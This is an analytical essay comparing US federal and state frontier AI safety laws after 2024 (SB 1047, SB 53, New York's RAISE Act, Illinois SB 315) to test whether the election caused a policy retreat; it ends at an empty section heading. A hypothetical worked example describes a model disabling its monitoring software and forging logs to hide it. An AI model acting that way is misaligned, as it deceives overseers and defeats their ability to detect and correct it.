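# State frontier AI laws after 2025 as a test of whether the 2024 US election caused the retreat from AI safety policy

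## The explanation being tested and what it predicts for the states

Frontier safety policy means public rules that aim to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Rules on biased hiring software, privacy, deepfakes and companion chatbots are a separate subject, though the same legislators often work on both. US state laws identify the most capable models, called frontier models, mainly by whether their training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These companies typically must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. A stricter law can also require an independent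 third party to audit whether the company follows its framework.

In 2023 the federal government was developing frontier AI safety policy. By the summer of 2025 it had cancelled the binding part and was warning states against burdensome rules. California, New York and Illinois wrote frontier safety laws anyway. The obvious explanation for the federal turn is the 2024 election, which gave control of the federal government to a coalition of Republicans and technology investors who wanted fewer rules. We can test this explanation against the states because the election left Democrats in control of those three. If support for frontier safety policy collapsed for some broader reason, it should have collapsed there as well.

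### Federal policy from 2023 to mid-2025

The main federal AI safety measure was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers matters other than frontier AI, such as civil rights, workers and labels for synthetic media. The short part on frontier AI defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

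Companies that developed such models had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behaviour and other flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Most state bills later used the 10^26 figure as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

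This regime was light, because companies owed the government reports but did not need its permission to release a model. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set up a bipartisan working group on AI in 2023, but Congress had still enacted no general framework by 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group. The reporting duty therefore depended on a document that the next president could cancel with a signature.

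Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His Executive Order 14148 revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was listed between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the order's opening section, which Congress later printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump complained about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but did not mention AI.

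Three days later, Trump gave his reasons in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy, ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. By then agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies, according to Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Fortune (2025). In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By late April, Axios (2025) judged the focus on AI safety "all but dead in D.C." In June, the Commerce Department renamed its Biden-era AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the German Marshall Fund's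 *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the institute's mission changed with its name, from the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation.

Three officials signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They wrote that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", a proposal covered in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025). They also wrote that Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws", which they described only as laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. At the launch, Trump called more bluntly for a "single federal standard", according to News From The States.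 That would mean preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

Yet the same plan keeps a good deal of safety work. It recommends a research programme on interpretability (finding out why a model produces the output it does) and on control, along with government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), published two months before the plan, had already found much continuity between the administrations, with the notable shift in framing, above all in the avoidance of the word "safety". That understates the change, because Washington dropped its obligations on companies much faster than it dropped its research. The Biden order required a company training a model above the threshold to report its safety tests to the government, and after January 2025 the order no longer bound anyone.

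### From election to appointments to policy

According to the partisan-turnover explanation, Trump won the election and gave AI policy to people from the tech-right coalition, who then shaped it. This coalition is the alliance of technology investors and executives with his second administration that favours light regulation. The explanation is causal, so it also implies that under a Democratic president, or a Republican who had staffed the White House differently, federal frontier safety policy would have continued more or less as before.

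This explanation is reconstructed from several sources, since nobody seems to have published it in quite this form. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), written in the first months of the new presidency, connects Trump's inauguration with the "deregulatory wind in DC" and adds that various big technology companies welcomed it. Two forecasts from the week of the election deserve more weight because they were made before Trump took office. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety rules, predicted in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) that Trump would "radically scale back" federal work on best practices for the industry, and noted that his technology allies supported this. On the other side of the debate, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections*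 (2024) to welcome a coming retreat from what it saw as regulatory excess. It also expected priorities to change in the states, and the state laws can test that prediction.

The appointments are well documented. In December 2024, Trump named Sacks, a venture capitalist, to a newly created post. *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024) reported that Sacks had raised money for Trump among technology donors, hosted a fundraiser at his San Francisco home that June, and was close to Vance. Executive Order 14179 then made the holder of his post one of three officials responsible for reviewing Biden's policies and drafting the new plan. Sacks's podcast co-hosted the event at which Trump presented that plan.

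But Trump promised to repeal Biden's order half a year before the fundraiser. He told a rally in Iowa in December 2023, little more than a month after Biden signed the order, that he would cancel it on day one (Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge and objected to "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as to the burden on innovation (Fortune, 2024). Other investors may have influenced Trump in 2023, but on the public record the repeal looks like an ordinary partisan reversal of a predecessor's work, which would have happened without Sacks. His influence is more plausible in the action plan and the campaign against state laws, which came later.

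Trump's appointees also differed in their views. Kara Frederick, formerly of the conservative Heritage Foundation, became a special assistant to Trump. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, quotes her as saying, "I don't think the Wild West has worked out in other areas".

The election almost certainly caused the repeal of the Biden order. It remains unclear whether the repeal would have led to a lasting retreat without the tech right, and whether support for frontier safety policy was declining anyway.

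### Rival explanations

Industry lobbying is the rival explanation with the most obvious appeal. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says AI companies insisted throughout 2023 that they were "pro-regulation", and thinks their later conduct revealed their real position. It also cites an October 2024 speech on AI and national security by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and then says the case against regulation became "the headlining message" under the Trump administration. On this view, companies were already pressing their case before Trump took office, and Democrats had begun to be receptive to it.

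*From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that in 2024 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to keep the AI Safety Institute. A year later OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying for the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story. I see no contradiction between these positions.

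in wanting both. A federal institute that tests models by agreement costs a developer little and lends it some credibility, while a state law with penalties can cost a good deal. Lobbying therefore explains hostility to binding rules better than hostility to safety work as such, and the federal record of 2025 has roughly that shape.

Another possible explanation is rivalry with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race, and dates its spread among policymakers worldwide from 2022, well before the election. But the rivalry hardly changed between administrations. Biden's officials faced the same competitor, and they expanded the controls on chip exports four times while also requiring safety reports. Rivalry alone therefore can't explain why the Trump administration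 took the race as a reason to drop the reports and Biden's did not. Abiri argues that the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who like simple stories, which brings the explanation back to lobbying and who holds office.

Fading public attention is a weak rival explanation, because there was little attention to begin with. In July 2024 Fortune noted that AI had not become a top concern for voters, and the Columbia Journalism Review's *From 'Mitigating Risks' to Ensuring 'Industry Leadership'* (2024) made a similar observation three weeks after the vote. Low attention also means that few people voted for Trump because of his AI policy, so the result affected frontier safety by changing who held office and gave little sign of what the public wanted on AI.

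Another possible reason is doubt about the risks themselves. Vance's phrase in Paris suggests impatience with the subject, but the signers of the Action Plan wrote of "emerging and unforeseen risks" that call for constant vigilance. An older survey also counts against doubt as the source of the partisan gap. In the 2022 and 2023 survey waves used in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Republican officials supported AI regulation less than Democratic officials did, but the two parties differed less over AI's effects than over regulation.

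All these rival explanations can contribute to a broader one, a general retreat in which support for frontier safety policy weakened across parties and levels of government, whoever held office. The best evidence for it comes from abroad, where American voters did not elect the governments. CSIS points out that the international AI Safety Summit of 2023 became the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026, and that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, describes a similar shift in worldwide discussion of AI, from an early focus on safety and ethics to the promotion of rapid action and innovation. In 14 texts by leading AI executives and investors, he also finds a rise in uncritical faith in technology after the launch of ChatGPT, two years before the election.

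### Party, coalition and office

The claim that "the Republicans turned against AI safety" does not distinguish between a party, a faction and a level of government. The survey of local officials shows that the party was already less supportive of AI regulation before the tech-right coalition took shape, but that does not mean the party and the coalition want the same thing now.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, lobbied against Sacks's policies at Mar-a-Lago and asked, in the NPR story, "Where's the risk mitigation?" Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, opposed a moratorium that would bar states from making or enforcing AI laws for some years. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described Republicans as openly split over the moratorium. In the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, the institute's Adam Thierer,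 who is skeptical of regulation, described a "vocal and growing group of conservatives" who distrust technology itself.

The office a politician holds also affects their position on the moratorium. UnHerd (2025) lists the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among its opponents, along with California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Unlike a White House adviser, a governor has a state's powers to defend, whatever he or she thinks of AI.

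Not all these people support frontier safety policy. Greene's stated reason was the right of states to make their own laws. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the new scepticism on the right as a mix of concerns about long-term risks and immediate harms, and the current wave of state policy addresses the immediate ones, such as chatbots that exploit children or worsen mental illness. A Republican legislature can be enthusiastic about regulating chatbots without being interested in whether a model could help make a pathogen.

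### Two measures of retreat

A legislature can retreat by passing no law or by passing a weak one. The test should measure separately whether a law passes and how strict it is, because the two measures can point in opposite directions. Strictness means whom the law covers, what it requires them to do and what happens if they don't.

The think tank CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals failed and that the more modest ones, which resemble what the industry already does, became law. Frontier safety policy therefore advanced after 2024 if measured by the number of laws passed, but retreated if those laws are compared with the heaviest proposals.

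How strict a state law looks also depends on what it is compared with. According to CSIS, SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went further than the European Union's AI Act in regulating general-purpose models. Almost any law looks like a retreat compared with that bill. Biden's order was less demanding and required companies to report to the government, whereas the state laws require them to publish a safety framework. A state law can therefore be weaker than SB 1047 and still require something the federal government never did.

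### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main one. Republican control has its own row because it is the explanation most similar to partisan turnover. Fading attention and doubts about the risks share a row because they predict nearly the same things.

| Explanation | Democratic-led states | Republican-led states left alone | Republican-led states under White House pressure | Federal policy if the coalition weakens |
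|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan turnover: the tech-right coalition gained federal power | Laws pass, about as strict as proposals from before the election | Some laws pass | Bills die or shrink after the White House steps in | Safety rules return, even under the same president |
| Republican control, with or without the tech right | Laws pass, about as strict as before | Bills fail without outside pressure | Bills fail, and pressure changes little | Deregulation continues while the party holds office |
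| General retreat | Few laws, or laws much weaker than earlier proposals | Few or weak laws | Few or weak laws, and pressure changes little | Little changes |
| Industry lobbying | Laws pass only in a form that large developers accept | The same | Bills fail where developers also object | Policy follows what developers want |
| Rivalry with China | Fewer and weaker laws, above all where developers have their headquarters | Fewer and weaker laws | Bills fail, with competition as the stated reason | Deregulation continues while the race looks close |
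| Fading attention or doubts about the risks | Few laws until an incident or a new capability | The same | The same | Rules return after an incident or a new capability, whoever advises the president |

Democratic-led states can help distinguish partisan turnover from a general retreat, but only if we consider both whether they passed laws and how strict those laws are. Strict laws there would be strong evidence against a general retreat, and no laws at all would be strong evidence for one. Weak laws would be harder to interpret, because we would also expect them from lobbying.

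Republican-led states should show whether the party or the coalition caused the retreat. If their legislatures advance frontier bills until someone from Washington intervenes, the coalition is the cause. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports such an intervention in Tennessee and adds that the administration let states go ahead with child protection rules for chatbots. But it is hard to find Republican-led states that Washington left alone. The Action Plan's threat to funding applied to every state from July 2025, and a legislator who has read about it may drop a bill before anyone from Washington intervenes.

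The last column is also hard to interpret because federal policy itself shifted. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, finds some of its tasks similar to those in the Biden order he had revoked. The new order is voluntary, but CIO Dive called it a "striking about-face". CSIS connects the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities and that the company released only to a restricted group in April 2026. If the coalition lost ground at about the same time, a shift in federal policy would fit the first and last rows equally well, and we could distinguish them only by knowing the sequence of events inside the White House.

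### Limits of the test

By mid-2026 only three states had enacted frontier safety laws, and they did not act independently. CSIS found that key state lawmakers had coordinated their efforts, that many of the same civil society groups worked on several of the bills, and that the same few companies gave their views on all of them. The three laws are therefore weaker evidence than three independent laws would be. Statistical methods can do little with so few connected cases, so the argument has to rest on who changed which clause, when, and after whose objection.

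States also differ in more than party. California is home to most of the leading AI companies, which gives its legislature more power over them and its governor more reason to keep them happy. Large states have the staff to write technical bills. Some of what looks like a party effect between states such as California and Tennessee may therefore come from size, wealth or the presence of the industry.

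The most serious problem is that the state laws may be partly a response to the federal retreat. CSIS describes the states as legislating "in the absence of a federal AI framework", and Center Forward gives a similar account. If California passed a law because the federal government had retreated, that law is weaker evidence than it seems of how much support there would have been for such a law otherwise. The retreat can't explain SB 1047, which California's legislature passed while Biden's order was still in force. But Congress had passed no framework then either, so even that bill addressed a gap in federal law.

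Strictness suffers less from this problem. A state that steps in for an absent federal government has a reason to pass a law but no obvious reason to make it weak. Federal threats, however, may lead a legislature that fears a lawsuit or the loss of federal money to pass a milder law than it wanted. Even a Democratic state's statute would then reflect the coalition's power. Only a softening that came before the election is free of this suspicion, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about five weeks before the election.

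## What the state laws require and what was dropped from them

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier safety laws after a stricter bill had failed. The California Legislature passed that bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 shows how much a Democratic legislature was willing to demand of AI companies before the election, which can be compared with the demands in four later texts from Democratic-led states.

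New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Newsom signed California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), that September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December, but *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) later replaced its June wording entirely. Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

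In the table below, fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data. Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The safety framework is called a "safety and security protocol" in the two older texts and a "frontier AI framework" in the three newer ones.

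| | SB 1047 (California, 2024, vetoed) | RAISE, June 2025 text (New York) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE as amended (New York, 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models above 10^26 operations and $100m in compute, or fine-tuned from one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10m | Developers that spent over $100m on compute for frontier models, including models distilled for over $5m | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500m in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
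| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties or $500m in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model's crimes; mass casualties from CBRN weapons; comparably grave harms | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage, from CBRN weapons or a model's crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage, from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, a model's crimes or loss of control | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
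| Safety framework | Before training; must meet a duty of reasonable care | Before deployment | Company must publish and follow it | Company must publish and follow it, "in detail" | Same as SB 53, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
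| Third-party audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | None | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None | Yes, for safety staff, with wider cover under the state's general law |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | None | None | None | None |
| Limit on deployment | No use or release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None based on risk; company must file a disclosure statement | None based on risk; company must file a disclosure statement |
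| Liability | Attorney General can seek damages, punitive damages and court orders | Attorney General can seek penalties and court orders | Attorney General can seek penalties | Attorney General can seek penalties | Attorney General can seek penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $10m, then $30m | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Start | Never; audits and main penalties were due in January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law, later moved to January 2027 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

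The three newer texts share whole paragraphs of definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they use "the same core regulatory template".

### From a ban on dangerous releases to a duty to follow one's own rules

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety framework that, if followed, would satisfy a legal duty of reasonable care. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. Each year the chief technology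 officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance.

The bill did not define "unreasonable risk", so a court would have had to decide what it meant. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court could have considered how good its framework was, whether the developer had followed it, how the framework compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer could therefore have followed its framework fully and still broken the law because the framework was poor.

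SB 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased model weights. The developer sets its own limits, including the level at which a capability becomes too dangerous, and the law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The state can penalise the developer for breaking its limits, misleading the public about them, or failing to publish or report what the law requires.

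Even so, breaking a voluntary promise can now lead to a penalty. A company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of penalties also gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks. New York's amended law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's wording gives regulators a better argument against vagueness, though it still sets no limit on risk.

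The June 2025 version of RAISE kept SB 1047's central idea by barring large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploying" included a company's own use of the model. New York's legislature passed this ban seven months after the election, so neither SB 1047's defeat nor the change of president had ended support for the idea. The 2026 amendment removed the ban.

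The same amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from 10 million dollars to 1 million, and for a repeat violation from 30 million to 3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original amounts happen to equal 10 and 30 percent of 100 million dollars, the minimum training cost under SB 1047's main threshold. SB 1047's maximum penalties would have risen with training cost, reaching 100 million dollars for a first violation and 300 million for a later one if a model cost a billion dollars to train. Under the enacted laws, a first violation can cost a company with 500 million dollars in revenue at most 0.2 percent of that revenue in any one state.

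SB 1047 would also have let California's Attorney General sue for damages, including punitive damages, and voided contracts that shifted liability from developers to their customers. None of the three enacted laws gives the Attorney General a claim for damages. Each leaves other laws and remedies in place, so someone injured by a model can still sue under ordinary law, but they can't rely on the specific duty of care that SB 1047 would have created.

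### Other provisions that legislators dropped

The shutdown duty, often called a kill switch, was one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, according to CSIS. It required a developer to be able to stop training a model and to stop every copy under its control, to describe in its framework when it would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. None of the four later texts contains this duty.

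SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what they intended to do with it, and be able to cut off their access. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should work. SB 53 has no such board and places no duties on cluster operators. California's Department of Technology only recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

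SB 53 itself had a stricter form for part of 2025. In July, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, proposed adding transparency duties and stronger whistleblower protection to a bill he had introduced earlier, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported at the time. Later changes cut it back. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists four of them:

- independent audits, which were to start in 2030, came out;
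- the revenue threshold for large developers rose from 100 million to 500 million dollars;
- models below the computing threshold fell outside the bill;
- the Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also notes that this last power was dropped. It could have mattered a good deal, because it would have let the state extend the law to a new kind of developer without another vote.

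Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both provisions were gone by the time the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, so the 2026 amendment did not remove them.

### Where the newer laws are stricter

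The enacted laws are stricter than SB 1047 in that they have no cost test. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars, so a developer could have avoided it by training a very large model cheaply. But the revenue test in the enacted laws exempts a well-funded startup with few sales from the heaviest duties, whereas SB 1047 would have covered such a startup if it had spent enough on computing.

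It is hard to tell how many models the computing threshold covers. CSIS, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. This is probably an undercount, since it depends on outside estimates of how much computing each model used.

The definition of catastrophe became narrower in some ways and broader in another. SB 1047 had a damage threshold of $500 million and a catch-all for other grave harms. The enacted laws require more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. But they also name a model's evasion of human control as a separate route to catastrophe, which SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE did not.

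The enacted laws also require large developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it, and a model that escapes control inside a company could do damage before the public knows it exists. SB 1047's ban and safety assessments covered internal use, but the bill did not require regular reports specifically on it.

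### A worked example: one incident under five texts

A hypothetical company had 600 million dollars in revenue in 2026 and operates in all three states. It spent 150 million dollars on computing to train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that the model has switched off its monitoring software and forged the logs to hide this. It did so during routine work inside the company, not in a test, and nobody was hurt. But the model is skilled at hacking, and the engineers conclude that a catastrophic cyberattack has become materially more likely.

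All three enacted laws treat this as a critical safety incident. The company must report the date, briefly describe what happened and explain why it qualifies. The state reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use. The next table includes the two older texts as if they had taken effect and applied to this company.

| Text | Who must receive the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty for a first failure to report |
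|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 | $1m |
| RAISE as amended | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $1m |
| SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Illinois Attorney General | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $1m |
| RAISE, June 2025 text | New York Attorney General; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $10m |
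| SB 1047 | California Attorney General | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $15m, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |

CSIS gives the usual Illinois reporting deadline as 15 days, but the enacted statute sets it at 72 hours. A company that must report to New York, Illinois and California will probably write its report for the 72-hour deadline in the first two states and send California the same facts 12 days early.

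The company risks $3 million in total penalties, or half a percent of its revenue, if it reports the incident to none of the three states. If it reports on time, it faces no penalty for the incident itself. California and New York could still seek a penalty if the company had broken its own framework, for example by never running a second monitoring system it had promised. Illinois would have a weaker case in March 2027 because its framework duty doesn't start until 2028.

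SB 1047's $15 million penalty is 10 percent of the $150 million spent on computing, and a repeat violation could have cost $45 million. But California might have been unable to collect anything for a late report alone, because the penalty applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The June version of RAISE was harsher on developers who failed to do paperwork without causing harm or imminent risk.

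If a model forges its own logs, the three enacted laws let the company keep using it as long as the company's own framework permits it. Under SB 1047 or the June version of RAISE, continued use would have been illegal if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop it. In this case, that difference is much bigger than the one between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline.

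If a model's behaviour puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three enacted laws require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The two older texts had no deadline shorter than 72 hours.

Under the enacted laws, stolen model weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a company would owe no incident report for a theft that hurt nobody. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The gap seems hard to defend in laws meant to give the government early warning, because thieves could remove the model's safeguards and misuse it months later.

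A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million would still have to report incidents, because that duty applies to every frontier developer. But the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that did not report an incident would break the law without facing the civil penalty.

### Illinois's audits and the claim that only modest laws pass

CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed while laws close to company practice passed, and SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act fit that finding well. The California Legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that a law was necessary because not all of them published enough consistent information. New York's amendment contains nearly the same statement. CSIS also found that the state laws share the core elements of a transparency proposal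 Anthropic wrote for legislators, though the laws add security measures.

Illinois complicates the finding because, from January 1, 2028, it requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this "a significant step further" than California and New York went.

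Illinois's audits also begin two years earlier than the 2030 start date in the draft of SB 53 that California abandoned. Legislators in California and New York had proposed audits and dropped them before Illinois made them compulsory. The CSIS finding therefore holds better for whole bills than for single provisions. SB 1047 failed, but its audit requirement, one of its strictest parts, became law in Illinois two years later.

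The Illinois audit is narrower than SB 1047's. The auditor checks the company's compliance and internal controls but does not have to test the model, although Morrison Foerster describes it as a safety audit "of frontier AI models". A company that publishes a lax framework and follows it can pass. SB 1047's auditor would also have checked compliance with the duty of reasonable care and the ban on dangerous releases. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have demanded the full audit report, while the Illinois statute lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from the copy they give the state.

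Even so, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents can discover that a company never did what it promised. Without an audit, the state largely depends on the company's own publications and on whistleblowers. New York can't rely much on whistleblowers, because RAISE adds no protections for them.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with European privacy law. If they do, Illinois's audit requirement could in practice raise the standard in California and New York too. Developers have to publish the audits on their websites, where regulators and customers in every state can read them.

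No one has yet had to carry out one of these audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audit duty starts a year after the rest of the law takes effect, which gives opponents time to seek changes. New York's release ban was dropped after the legislature voted for it and before companies had to comply.

The Illinois General Assembly made the audits harder to avoid through a federal substitute. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, each state may let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois has a similar option, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This condition keeps weaker federal guidance from replacing the state's law, but it would not stop Congress from overriding that law.

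New York also regained some strictness in 2026 through a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office, which has no counterpart in California, can write rules to implement RAISE and can consider additional reporting and publication duties. Large developers pay for its work and must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can't use its rulemaking power to restore the release ban, but it could require more information without a new statute.

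### Which way strictness moved

A crude way to see the direction of change is to count how many of seven demanding features each bill has: a ban on dangerous releases, a shutdown duty, yearly audits, whistleblower protection, claims for damages, a general reporting deadline of 72 hours, and maximum penalties of at least 10 million dollars. SB 1047 had all seven, the June version of RAISE had three, and SB 53 had one. The amended RAISE Act also has one, and SB 315 has three.

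The count gives a release ban and a whistleblower clause equal weight, although they aren't equally important. SB 1047 is the strictest under any sensible weighting. The June version of RAISE had a release ban but no audit requirement, while SB 315 has the reverse, so which is stricter depends on how one values the two provisions. Still, the drop from 2024 to 2025 is large, and the recovery in 2026 is partial and mostly confined to Illinois.

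Using SB 1047 as the starting point is complicated because the legislature passed it but the governor never signed it. The bills that legislatures passed became less strict between August 2024 and June 2025, though in two different states. But the requirements that governors signed into law grew from none in 2024 to SB 53 in 2025 and mandatory audits in 2026. People who believe in a general retreat will prefer the first comparison, and those who blame the election will prefer the second. Signed laws seem to be a better measure of policy in force, and passed bills a better measure of what legislators were willing to attempt.

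The bills' wording doesn't show why provisions were dropped. A legislator could cut an audit requirement to win over a company, avoid a veto or keep federal money. Some deletions may also have been good drafting. The June version of RAISE covered models distilled from larger ones, and CSIS thinks New York's legislators probably dropped this because developers could find other ways to build small, powerful models.

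The RAISE bill had lost its audit requirement and whistleblower protection by June 2025, before the White House threatened state funding in its July action plan, so that threat can't have caused those cuts. But Congress was already debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws when New York's Senate approved the bill, and the state's legislators knew that federal law might soon override whatever they passed.

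## How the laws were made in California, New York and Illinois

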